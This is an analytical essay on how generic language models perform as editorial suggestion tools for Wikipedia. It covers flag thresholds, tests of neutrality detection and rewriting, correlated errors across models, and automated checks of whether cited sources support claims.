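| Cost of a false flag (F) | Cost of a missed problem (M) | Flag when the probability of a problem exceeds |
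|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.95 |

Suppose a passage has a 60% chance of breaking the puffery rule. An editor would see a flag if the threshold were one third, but not if it were 0.8. The lower threshold might suit experienced editors, who can dismiss a wrong flag in a few seconds, while the higher one might suit newcomers, who could give up after a false accusation. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, states that "decision thresholds are value-laden." Here the choice depends on how much the platform cares about keeping newcomers compared with removing puffery, which data about the passage can't settle.

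Engineers often use a threshold of 0.5 without discussing it. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this a convention and notes that it makes sense if both mistakes are equally bad and the prediction model is correctly specified. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which concerns the allocation of donor kidneys, explicitly treats one kind of error as half as bad as the other, which gives a threshold of two thirds. It also reports results for six other ratios, so readers who disagree with this one can look up another.

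The hackathon prototype's model returns a list of violations, which may be empty, but no probability that anyone could disagree with. The prompt requires the model to be "certain". If that means 95% sure, the formula implies that a false flag is 19 times as bad as a missed problem, and at 99% it is 99 times as bad. It seems unlikely that anyone had such a ratio in mind. The threshold the model applies comes from its training and may correspond to a much lower probability. The platform therefore gets a trade-off between false flags and missed problems that it has not seen or chosen.

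The prompt also requires the model to return an empty list whether it finds a passage acceptable or is unsure about it. An editor can't tell these cases apart, although a second opinion would help with the doubtful passages.

### What the editor never sees

An editor can reject a bad suggestion but has nothing to review when the tool fails to make a good one. The hackathon prototype works paragraph by paragraph, so it can flag a loaded adjective but can't detect that an article omits the main criticism of its subject. Both are neutrality problems, and the omission is usually more serious, but editors who relied on such a tool would probably spend more of their time on adjectives.

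The order of the suggestions matters for the same reason. Someone with ten minutes will start at the top. If a platform had sorted the suggestions from the January test by the model's scores, a useless one would have come first. Smart Compose goes further than ranking and shows the writer only the top suggestion. Chen and colleagues explain that Google set the confidence threshold for showing it based on how often the company wanted suggestions to appear.

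Media researchers call this kind of selection gatekeeping. A suggestion system determines which flaws editors see, just as a newspaper's gatekeepers choose which stories reach readers. Research on values in design adds that technical choices can regulate people much as rules do. Palla and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea of "code as law" to make this point. They worry that if models handle simple, well-structured rules best, platforms may over time come to prefer such rules, even where a vaguer one would serve people better. They compare this to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which made local stations more alike. Neumann and colleagues expect something similar in volunteer communities, which might reword their guidelines to stop models from misreading them. These are only predictions, but they describe how a model's defaults could end up in the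 written rules.

### Do flags change what people do?

This matters mainly if editors pay attention to flags, and the best evidence that they do comes from an older system. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied an optional Wikipedia tool that puts coloured flags on recent edits which a machine-learning model rates as probably damaging. Edits that score just above a threshold get a flag and almost identical edits just below it don't, so comparing the two gives a good estimate of the flag's own effect.

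Volunteers undid between 5.5% and 5.8% of edits just below the threshold for a yellow flag ("maybe damaging") and about 17% of edits just above it. At the orange threshold ("likely damaging"), the share rose from about 25% to about 47%. The researchers describe the thresholds as arbitrary, yet moving one would have changed whether many edits were undone.

The flags didn't necessarily make Wikipedia worse. An orange flag on an edit by someone without an account slightly reduced the chance that a third editor would reverse a decision to undo it. The size of the effect may not carry over to wording suggestions from a generic model, because the flags concerned whole edits and the model behind them had learned from Wikipedia's own edits, many labelled by volunteers. Whether people check suggestions carefully enough for the judgement to remain theirs is a separate question.

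The tool also shows how to make a threshold visible. Red flags are rarer and more often right than yellow ones, which catch more damage but raise more false alarms. Volunteers see only orange and red flags by default, but they can change this. Staff have also adjusted the thresholds in response to feedback from the communities.

### Can a model judge without intending anything?

Calling a suggestion an editorial judgement means that the system's behaviour settles a question that an editor would otherwise settle by judgement. Buyl and colleagues use "discretion" for models in roughly this sense, while warning that verbs like "act" can give a misleading picture of software. A model has no intentions, and one could argue that only someone who weighs reasons can make a judgement, but this is partly a dispute about words. An online form that offers only "Mr" and "Mrs" as titles has no intentions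 either, but it settles what people can call themselves, and they may reasonably ask who chose the options.

Randomness is a better reason for doubt. If an editor settled a question about the word "landmark" by tossing a coin, nobody would call the result a judgement. Some model verdicts resemble a coin toss, such as those that depended on how Spotify's researchers phrased the same policy. Others follow a pattern. Buyl and colleagues compared how three off-the-shelf models and human annotators ranked conflicting principles, and found significant differences. A model that regularly puts one principle ahead of another has something like an editorial line, whoever put it there. Verdicts that change with small differences in wording are better described as arbitrary. A platform can find out which kind of model it has by running the same passages through several rewordings of its prompt.

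### Gmail's missing pronouns

In January 2018, before Google launched Smart Compose, a company researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the model suggested "Do you want to meet him?", according to Global News. The model had picked up the association between investors and men from its training text, and nobody at Google had chosen it. Google replaced this default with a deliberate choice.

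The team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds. None removed the bias well enough to be worthwhile, so they stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns at all. Product manager Paul Lambert said that this affected fewer than 1% of cases where Smart Compose would have proposed something. He explained that "Not all 'screw ups' are equal", which is the reasoning behind the threshold formula. The more harm a wrong suggestion would do, the closer the threshold gets to 1, and at some point it is simpler never to make the suggestion.

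Google had trained this model itself, but a platform with a generic model could filter out pronouns in the same way once somebody had noticed the problem, and someone would then be responsible for that choice. Lambert could give reasons for Google's filter, and a critic could answer that "her" is safe when the previous email is plainly about a woman.

However, companies don't always disclose their deliberate choices. Google told Mashable that the ban was in place when Smart Compose launched in May, but the company only revealed it that November. Such choices don't have to serve the writer, either. Google also kept its predictive features from mentioning its business rivals, and someone whose email program never suggested a competitor's name would have been unlikely to notice.

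## How well do generic models apply a platform's own rules?

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the defaults of three off-the-shelf models match the Wikipedia community's judgement in applying its neutrality policy. The models were poor at spotting biased wording. They were better at fixing it, but changed far more than Wikipedia's editors had.

The passages came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, a collection of revisions that editors made between 2004 and 2019. Each entry shows a passage before and after an editor changed it to make it more neutral. The corpus covers only biased wording, such as loaded adjectives, and not whether an article gives each view a fair share of space, which nobody could judge from one passage. The models were therefore tested on the part of neutrality that they had the best chance of getting right without seeing the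 article.

### Spotting biased passages

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT 3.5, and Mistral's Mistral-Medium. The researchers gave each model either a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's own guidelines, or those guidelines plus notes on the kinds of bias in the corpus. They tried each prompt with and without ten labelled examples from the same topic, which made six prompts per model and 18 combinations in all. They tested each combination on 300 passages, half of them biased, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

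The best combination, GPT-4 with Wikipedia's guidelines and no examples, was right about 64% of the time, and the average across all 18 combinations was 58%. The best of 18 noisy scores is usually slightly too high, so GPT-4's average of 61% is probably a fairer figure. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts, so including Wikipedia's guidelines did not reliably help a model apply them.

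The models also erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased. Given its accuracy, it must have flagged nearly four in five of the neutral ones. Mistral-Medium erred towards calling passages neutral, and GPT-4 was balanced. The prompts and passages were the same, so these differences came from the models. A platform that chose between them would also have been choosing how strictly to apply its rules, possibly without knowing it. Examples reduced ChatGPT 3.5's share of "biased" verdicts to 59%, but its accuracy barely changed.

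The models did best when a passage contained an obviously biased phrase, such as "brilliant demonstration", and tended to miss subtler bias. They also wrongly flagged strong words in harmless contexts. For example, GPT-4 flagged a passage reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. It objected to "loaded language" and to an opinion stated as fact, although the passage only described what the advertisement said. The invented sentence about historians who call a novel a landmark raises the same problem.

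An editor would see worse results than these scores suggest, because most paragraphs in a real article are neutral. Across all the combinations, the models recognised 63% of the biased passages and 53% of the neutral ones. At those rates, if they checked 1,000 paragraphs, 100 of them biased, they would correctly flag 63 and wrongly flag 423 (47% of the other 900). Only about 13% of the flags would be right. Even a model that was 90% accurate on both kinds would raise 90 false flags and 90 correct ones.

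However, the test was hard, and its labels were imperfect because each reflects one editor's decision at one time. A passage labelled "neutral" is the version that editor left, and it may still contain bias that a model would be right to flag. People also find it difficult to detect bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier study in which crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time. That task was different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the researchers think the models may be better than random individuals and worse than expert editors.

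Results from Reddit, where each forum has its own rules, were also mixed. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kolla and colleagues, who gave a model the rules of nine forums. The model left 92% of acceptable posts alone but caught only 43% of the posts that broke a rule.

### Rewriting them

For the second task, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages in four ways. The researchers used two methods, each with and without an instruction to change only what was necessary. In one method, GPT-4 rewrote the passage directly. In the other, known as constitutional AI, it first criticised the passage and then used the criticism to revise it.

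They then compared the words that GPT-4 removed with the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed from the same passages:

| How GPT-4 rewrote the passage | Share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | Share of GPT-4's removals that the editors had also made |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise first, no limit on changes | 89% | 29% |
| Criticise first, only necessary changes | 82% | 36% |
| Rewrite directly, no limit on changes | 77% | 37% |
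| Rewrite directly, only necessary changes | 67% | 47% |

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of its own removals matched theirs. Telling it to edit with restraint helped somewhat, but it then missed more of what the editors had cut. Even in the most restrained version, fewer than half of its removals matched the editors'.

GPT-4 also added a lot. Not counting common words like "the", editors removed an average of 2.4 words and added 1.4, while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0. Some of the additions were harmless, but others brought back the problem the edit was meant to fix. After an editor objected to the word "noted" in a mention of the photographer Mathew Brady, one of GPT-4's versions dropped the word but called Brady "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

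Other changes affected the meaning. In one passage, the writer regretted that people in Java rarely used a language, especially because they thought it was outdated. The editor removed "Unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions also replaced the speakers' reason with "changes in linguistic preferences", a vaguer and slightly different claim.

### Why did readers prefer the model's versions?

The researchers also asked 147 people in the United States, recruited online, to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' versions without knowing which was which. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot that allowed ties, people rated 21% of the pairs as comparable but still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editors', so the preference wasn't just a result of forcing people to pick one.

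This doesn't show that GPT-4 applied Wikipedia's policy better than the editors did. The raters had read a short introduction to neutral language and answered three practice questions. They saw a passage and two revisions of it, so they could judge which revision sounded more neutral. An editor also has to consider the rest of the article, what the sources support, and whether a change is needed at all.

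Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that RLHF explains part of the result, because it favours text that the general public likes, and these raters were much closer to the general public than to Wikipedia's editors. Bayer and Bri suggest another possibility in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*. Editors may keep their changes small, even when a heavier edit would be more neutral, because they want to stay on good terms with whoever wrote the passage, a concern that an outsider comparing two texts has no reason to share.

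Editors' opinion matters more for judging whether a model follows Wikipedia's policy, because they write the policy and decide how it applies. Readers' opinion matters for judging whether an article seems fair and is easy to read, and a community would be wrong to ignore it completely. But a platform could easily confuse the two questions. If the Wikimedia Foundation tested rewrites by asking readers which version was more neutral, it might conclude that the model followed the policy well and then be surprised when editors undid the model's changes.

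The editors weren't always right either. According to one article, a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version. The researchers thought the models had arguably applied the policy more faithfully here, and that seems right.

Another example is less convincing. In a passage about a wrestler, GPT-4 changed "gimmick" to "persona", while the editor had kept "gimmick". In professional wrestling, "gimmick" is the ordinary word for a performer's character. An editor who knew the subject probably wouldn't take it as an insult, though a general reader might.

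### Would a newer model do better?

The scores are almost certainly out of date. ChatGPT 3.5 came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the researchers first released their results in 2024, two years before the conference version. Nobody seems to have published the same test with models from 2025 or 2026, although it would be cheap to run.

GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models, and the researchers thought that larger ones might do better still. A current model should have little trouble noticing that an advertisement, not the article, called Obama a hypocrite. Current models also handle long instructions better than ChatGPT 3.5 did.

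But some of the disagreements had little to do with ability. A model can't work out by reasoning alone whether the editors of wrestling articles accept "gimmick", or how much of someone else's paragraph it is polite to rewrite. The researchers suggest a related reason for the low scores, which is that a model may learn a general notion of neutrality so thoroughly from the web that a prompt can't adapt it to one community. If so, fine-tuning might be necessary. Their experiment can't distinguish this from a lack of ability, but repeating it with current models would help to settle the question.

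More recently, for *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. The editors' experience ranged from about ten edits to more than 159,000, and most used ChatGPT.

The editors described patterns in model output much like those in the neutrality experiment. One said models tend to write phrases like "it's one of the best", especially when writing from scratch. Another said models use English expressions that Wikipedia normally doesn't. The editors also complained about unsuitable and invented sources.

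Experienced editors still found the models useful. One, who usually wrote about business, asked ChatGPT about a vegetable and learned of a hybrid that the article didn't mention, then checked the fact and added it. Another regularly asked models what "the average reader would think". Given the raters' preferences, this seems a sensible use of a generic model, and perhaps a better one than asking it what a Wikipedia editor would think.

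These editors got good results by checking the output, rewriting it heavily and throwing some of it away. They relied on knowledge that would be hard to put in a prompt. One editor with 20 years of experience described knowing "in my gut" what belonged in Wikipedia, and expected a new user to just "accept, accept, accept". A newcomer said they had read a model's output several times but could not tell which parts were unwanted until another editor pointed them out.

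Other volunteers quickly spotted and rejected model-assisted work from newcomers, but they warmly praised one experienced editor for a copyedit that ChatGPT had done.

Sixteen interviews can't show how often any of this happens. The participants had all chosen to use a model, and some of the claims about newcomers came from experienced editors. The participants also used chatbots rather than a tool the platform had designed and tested. A careful platform could filter out some of the worst output, but newcomers might also trust a suggestion more if it came from Wikipedia.

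### Jimmy Wales and the rejected draft

In July 2025, Jimmy Wales proposed using a model to advise newcomers, as 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reported the following month. Wikipedia volunteers review draft articles before publication, and many use a helper script that sends a standard message when they reject one. Wales had found a draft that had received the same message twice, several years apart, although someone had tried to improve it in between. He couldn't tell what the rejection referred to, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and got advice that seemed "pretty good".

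Wales agreed that a thoughtful human reply would be better, but said volunteers don't have time to write one for every draft. He suggested that an AI-written note could be more helpful than the template. The problem he described is real, and a newcomer who gets the same form letter twice may well give up.

However, editors who read ChatGPT's advice found basic mistakes, according to passages of the 404 Media article that brucethemoose, a commenter on the forum Lemmy, copied out:

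- It suggested citing a source that was not in the draft.
- It suggested relying on Harvard Business School press releases. Wikipedia's policies explicitly treat press releases as non-independent, so they can't help to show that a subject deserves an article.
- It confused verifiability with notability (whether a subject qualifies for an article) and due weight (how much space each view should get).

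Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) referred to the source missing from the draft as "non-existent sources". That would be a more serious error than the quoted passage describes, because a source can be missing from the draft without being invented.

A commenter there guessed that Wales had asked a naive question and that ChatGPT would do much better if given the policy documents. This is plausible for the press releases, because the rule is explicit and the model would only have to find and follow it. It is less plausible for judgements about tone, since the guidelines made no clear difference in the neutrality experiment. Wales's test was one conversation about one draft, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

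The editors' objection applies even to a low error rate, though. One warned that if the advice were wrong "even 5% of the time", newcomers would learn a skewed version of the policies and might repeat it to others. A note would usually make several points about policy. If it made five, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 23% of notes would contain at least one error. These notes should be compared with the template, which is accurate but so vague that even Wikipedia's co-founder couldn't use it. Neither is obviously better for a newcomer, but a trial could compare how many recipients of each go on to produce an acceptable draft.

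### What the model doesn't see

A context-blind suggestion can miss several kinds of local fact:

- **Talk-page consensus:** Editors may have agreed on an awkward wording because every smoother one misled somebody. A model that sees only the sentence may suggest one of the smoother ones.
- **Earlier disputes:** Over three years, editors of the article on clean coal technology rewrote its 39 distinct facts 142 times, according to research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite. The current text doesn't show whether a sentence is a careless first draft or the end of a long argument.
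- **Rules for contentious topics:** English Wikipedia restricts who can edit some articles and how often editors can undo each other's changes. A suggestion that would be routine elsewhere could get a newcomer into trouble there.
- **Exceptions:** Examples include the false flag on "hypocrite" and the Americanised "flavours" in the January 2026 test.
- **Other language editions' rules:** One editor told Zhou and colleagues that ChatGPT sometimes translated links and references wrongly when moving an article between languages, although this is a technical error more than a misreading of the local rules.

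Models' mistakes about exceptions are well documented, but there is no comparable public example of a bad suggestion traced to a missing talk-page discussion, an old dispute or a contentious-topic rule. Such errors probably happen, because a model can't take account of a discussion it never receives, but how often is unknown.

The usual test can't measure how well a model applies a platform's rules, because it only compares the model's verdict on an isolated passage with an editor's. If they disagree, the model may have misunderstood the policy, or the editor may have known something about the article that the model didn't. A platform could learn more by asking editors why they reject suggestions and offering "already discussed" as one of the reasons.

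### One model, many platforms

A flaw in a popular model can affect every platform that uses it, whereas one volunteer's bad habit affects only the articles that volunteer edits. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argues that a few foundation models could come to set the norms for online speech around the world, a situation it calls "algorithmic monoculture". The report's example is content about Palestine, which platforms have disproportionately classed as terrorist. If a foundation model has learned this tendency, every platform that builds on the model will inherit it unless that platform corrects it.

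This is an advocacy group's argument rather than a measurement. Wisniak also assumes that most platforms fine-tune the models they use, which gives them at least one chance to correct a bias. A platform that uses an off-the-shelf model doesn't have that chance.

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed monoculture among employers who rank the same job applicants. They showed that each employer can gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but that the employers can make worse hires overall if they all switch to the same one, because when one of them overlooks a good applicant, the others do too.

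The same reasoning applies to reviewers of a text. Suppose N reviewers are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. Averaging their judgements then reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent reviewers would:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten reviewers are worth about 1.4 reviewers with unrelated errors. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, so ten would be worth 2.2. Using several models is better than using one several times, but by much less than one might hope.

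Other measurements show that different companies' models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests overlapping training data and similar post-training and architecture as possible causes.

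When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade weaker models, it overestimated their accuracy because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A platform that follows Wisniak's recommendation to use several models might therefore still miss errors if it has one model check another's suggestions.

Some of these numbers probably overstate the problem. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, every other sensible forecaster, human or model, was probably wrong in the same direction. Their errors correlate because the event was surprising, whether or not they think alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Even independent models would agree more often than random guessers, for example, because some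 wrong answers are more tempting than others.

None of these studies measured editorial judgements, and the neutrality experiment partly conflicts with their findings. ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium leaned in opposite directions, so two platforms using them would have had different biases. But both were fairly weak models. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found also holds for editorial rules, better models will agree with each other more, including where they disagree with a community. Running several current models on the same passages would show whether their false flags coincide.

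### Aren't human editors biased too?

Human editors are often inconsistent. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat the editors' decisions as the correct answers but acknowledge that editors may disagree with each other. One editor strengthened a claim about herbal medicine in an edit that was supposed to make it more neutral. A model that applies one standard to every article could improve on volunteers who are strict about some subjects and lenient about their favourites.

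The usual defence of human editors is that there are many of them and their biases partly cancel out, as one editor argued about the article summaries in 2025. The formula supports this if the biases are fairly independent. Ashkinaze and colleagues also cite research finding that editors who engage with opposing views help keep articles neutral. People can also ask an editor for reasons, argue, and sometimes change the editor's mind, including about the next article, whereas arguing with a generic model changes nothing for the next user.

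But human biases aren't always independent. According to a 2025 article by Car and Šobota, summarised by Bayer and Bri, right-wing administrators on Croatian Wikipedia manipulated entries to distort history and used the neutrality and verifiability policies to suppress dissent. That community had a monoculture without any language model. A generic model that closely followed the local rules and past decisions would have reproduced the distortion. One with more conventional defaults might have flagged it, though the administrators might have hidden the flags.

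## Why are suggestions about sources hard to get right?

When a model misjudges the tone of a sentence, it at least has the sentence. A suggestion about a source also depends on a second document, and often on the reputation of whoever published it. It can involve three questions that are easy to run together:

- Does the source support the claim?
- Is the source reliable?
- Is the source suitable for this claim?

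Suppose an article cites a brewery's website for the claims that the brewery opened in 1987 and that it makes the country's best stout. If both claims appear on the website, it supports them, and a person or a model can check this by comparing the two texts. Judging whether the website is reliable takes outside knowledge, because neither text shows whether the brewery usually gets its facts right. Whether a source is suitable also depends on the claim. Most editors would accept a brewery's word for its opening date but not for the quality of its stout.

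A card that reads "consider a better source" could refer to any of these problems, so the editor wouldn't know whether to reread the website, look up the publisher or find a beer critic. The Wikimedia Foundation's 2026 work on source verification covers only support, which is the easiest of the three to automate but still turned out to be difficult.

### Why check at all?

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports on 178 articles that Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged as AI-written. Only 7% had invented sources, but more than two thirds failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant-sounding source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence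 failed.

An invented source is easy to expose because nobody can find it, but someone has to read a real source to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Wiki Education's staff probably spent far longer cleaning up these articles than the editors had spent creating them. The Foundation's staff quote the finding in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, the task on the Foundation's public tracker that proposes an automated check. The finding doesn't show how often ordinary citations fail, because a detector had flagged these articles as suspicious.

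Wiki Education uses Pangram only to choose which text a person should check. In its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff say they would also like a broader automated way to compare claims with sources.

Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, as saying that matching individual claims with the sources behind them "is where AI usually completely breaks down." Ross was describing models that write articles, which can attach a citation to a sentence without having the source's text. A checking tool gives the model both texts and asks it to compare them, which is a much easier task.

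There is also some evidence that generic models find mistakes that people have missed. For 31 days from October 5, 2025, Tilman Bayer asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in the day's featured article, which volunteers rate among Wikipedia's best. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that in 28 of the 31 articles, the model found at least one error that Bayer considered valid. Bayer checked each report before correcting anything. The errors could be of any kind, so the result doesn't measure source verification, but it suggests that models could help with it.

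### From 300 edits to 192 web pages

A source-checking tool has to find the claim that a footnote belongs to, find a link in the footnote, fetch the linked page, strip out menus and advertising, and only then ask a model whether the page supports the claim. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* records how Isaac, a member of the Foundation's staff, took 300 English Wikipedia edits from December 2025 through these stages:

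| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Edits tagged as adding a reference | 300 | |
| Edits whose text was still available | 292 | 8 deleted versions |
| Edits with a claim and a link | 251 | 20 citations without a link (to a book, for example), 13 edits without a new citation, 8 citations without a clear claim |
| Linked pages that returned content | 192 | 46 blocked or missing pages, 13 that never loaded |

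Some of the 192 pages, about another 10%, were also useless because they held only a paywall notice, an abstract, or content the software couldn't extract, even though it counted them as successes. Isaac concluded that a tool couldn't evaluate almost half of citations, whatever model it used. The rounded losses at each stage (10%, 25% and 10%) add up to 45%, or slightly less if each applies only to what remained after the previous one. Isaac expects the share to grow as more websites block automated visitors.

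The tool can't read books or paywalled journals, which are often the best sources for an encyclopedia. It would therefore mostly flag citations to free web pages, and an editor could avoid a flag by citing a book that nobody has checked. The art historian Oliver Wunsch told Wiki Education's panel that chatbots already favour free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. A checker that could verify only free pages might push editors towards those sources too.

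Blocked pages can also cause false flags. If a website returns an "access denied" notice and the software passes it to the model as the source, the model will correctly classify the notice as not supporting the claim, and the editor will see a warning about a good citation.

Tools for scientific papers have similar trouble. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype that helps peer reviewers check citations. The prototype found open-access full text for 57.6% of references. It found the passage relevant to a claim in 98% of abstracts but only 68% of complete papers. Length makes the search harder, and some tools avoid the problem by cutting the source short. A volunteer tool for Wikipedia, maintained by an editor called Alaexis, kept only the first 12,000 characters of each page when Isaac looked at it. If a long official report supports a claim on its thirtieth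 page, a tool like this will probably flag the claim as unsupported.

Isaac and Alaexis also differed on what counts as the claim. Isaac took the full sentence around a footnote, while Alaexis took the text between that footnote and the previous one. If a sentence has three footnotes, each supporting a different part, Isaac's method requires every source to support the whole sentence. Alaexis's method may leave the model with a fragment that makes little sense on its own. Alaexis wrote that the existing tools couldn't handle claims like these.

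### How much of a sentence must a source support?

One new editor's sentence described Soundgarden as among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, when the band joined A&M Records in 1989. Isaac counted four components:

- The band signed with A&M Records.
- The signing took place in 1989.
- A&M counts as a major label.
- Soundgarden played grunge, and few other grunge bands had reached a major label by then.

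A source might confirm the 1989 signing and call it surprising, but not mention grunge or describe A&M as a major label. Isaac suspected that many editors would accept this and rely on other sources for the rest. A model that checks each detail separately could reasonably classify the source as supporting only part of the claim, or not much of it.

Both readings get the text right, but they differ on how much evidence one footnote has to provide. The verifiability policy doesn't settle this for every sentence. If the prompt doesn't settle it either, the model's default does, and the tool has made an implicit editorial judgement. The Soundgarden sentence was fairly typical. The first fifty claims in Isaac's sample had 4.5 components on average, and some had more than ten, often because they listed a person's awards or roles.

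Isaac checked the first 51 claims by hand:

| What Isaac found | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The source clearly supported the whole claim | 30% |
| It supported part of the claim | 25% |
| It did not support the claim | 25% |
| It was not in English | 10% |
| It was behind a paywall, broken or redirected | 10% |

These claims all came from people with fewer than ten edits, because Isaac had sorted the sample by experience and started with the newest editors. We can't use these claims to estimate how often citations fail across Wikipedia. Alaexis had found far fewer unsupported claims in a separate dataset, and Isaac agreed that the lower figure was probably closer to the general rate.

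The partly supported claims matter most for a suggestion tool, because how it handles them would affect new editors far more than most improvements to the model. If it flagged them along with the unsupported ones, half of these newcomers' claims would get a warning, compared with a quarter if it flagged only the unsupported ones.

Even the people building these tools used different standards to categorize claims. One claim was that future space missions might use paint made from radiation-resistant fungi. The source discussed such paint in connection with space travel, but Isaac saw nothing in it about future missions. Isaac marked the claim as unsupported because it seemed closer to original research than to a missing detail. Alaexis put every claim that wasn't clearly supported or unsupported into the middle category, which might have included this one.

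Alaexis also remembered cases where the source hedged a statement or attributed it to somebody, but the article presented it as fact. A component-by-component check could find every component in the source and still miss this problem.

### Two small tests of generic models

Foundation staff initially thought that this task would need a specialised model. Isaac's first prototype used a small one, with 770 million weights, and it didn't seem effective. Isaac then tried gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights, on 37 of the hand-checked claims, using the prompt that Alaexis had written for the volunteer tool.

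The model was good at recognising unsupported claims, mixed on partly supported ones, and too strict on supported ones. It disagreed with Isaac on five of those that Isaac considered supported:

- In two cases, the software hadn't passed on the date of the source, and the model made wrong assumptions about it.
- In two, the model wanted evidence for a minor detail, such as the singer Sabrina Carpenter being American.
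- In one, the source gave a few examples, and the article said "many".

Including the date should fix the first two. The others are like the Soundgarden case. Isaac thought it reasonable for the model to point out the minor details, and expected that a moderator who knew the subject could easily confirm them. That is true, but somebody still has to do it each time. These were Isaac's initial impressions, and he hadn't calculated accuracy figures, so the test mainly shows that a fairly small generic model is worth trying.

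Alaexis compared several models on a larger set of labelled citations. The summary on Wikimedia Phabricator is easy to misread because it counts a *supported* citation as the positive class. Claude, the best performer, had a "specificity (true negative rate)" of about 70%, so it caught about 70% of the *unsupported* citations. The summary also gives Claude "less than 15% of false positives", which can't use the same convention, because a specificity of 70% would mean a false positive rate of 30%.

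*AI Source Verification*, the tool's own page by Alaexis, clarifies that the tool detects about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. The summary and the tool's page are harder to reconcile on open models. The summary describes these as "a bit worse but not by much", whereas the tool's page says that commercial models significantly outperform its free option. A platform that wants to run open models on its own servers would need to know which is right.

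### When most citations are fine

Catching 70% of problems while wrongly flagging 15% of good citations sounds respectable. As with neutrality flags, though, much depends on how common the problems are. If b is the share of citations that are unsupported, the share of flags that are right is

0.70 × b / (0.70 × b + 0.15 × (1 − b)).

For 1,000 citations, this gives:

| Share of citations that are unsupported | Problems caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
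|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 5% | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| 10% | 70 | 135 | 34% |
| 25% | 175 | 113 | 61% |
| 90% | 630 | 15 | 98% |

The first two rows are probably closest to ordinary Wikipedia articles. In Alaexis's testing, roughly one reference in 20 to 50 had a real problem, and the tool's page warns users that most hits will be false positives. The 25% row matches the share of clear failures among the newest editors in Isaac's sample. The last row is a guess at the rate in the AI-written articles that Wiki Education found, where nearly every cited sentence failed.

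The arithmetic holds only if the tool performs equally well everywhere, which is unlikely. An irrelevant source is easier to catch than a sentence that slightly overstates a good source, and the mix of these problems will vary between groups of editors. But even with a much better tool, most flags would still be wrong when problems are rare. If only 5% of citations are unsupported, halving the rate of false flags to 7.5% would raise the share of correct flags from 20% to 33%.

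So the same tool could be excellent for checking suspicious new articles but tiresome on established ones. By the threshold formula given earlier, a flag with a 20% chance of being right is worth showing only if missing a problem is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm. A patroller who was going to check the references anyway might accept such flags. Staff who work on moderation tools told Isaac that checking references is one of the slower parts of reviewing, especially for drafts with many of them. A false flag does more harm to a newcomer who has just added a first citation, and Alaexis warned against discouraging new editors.

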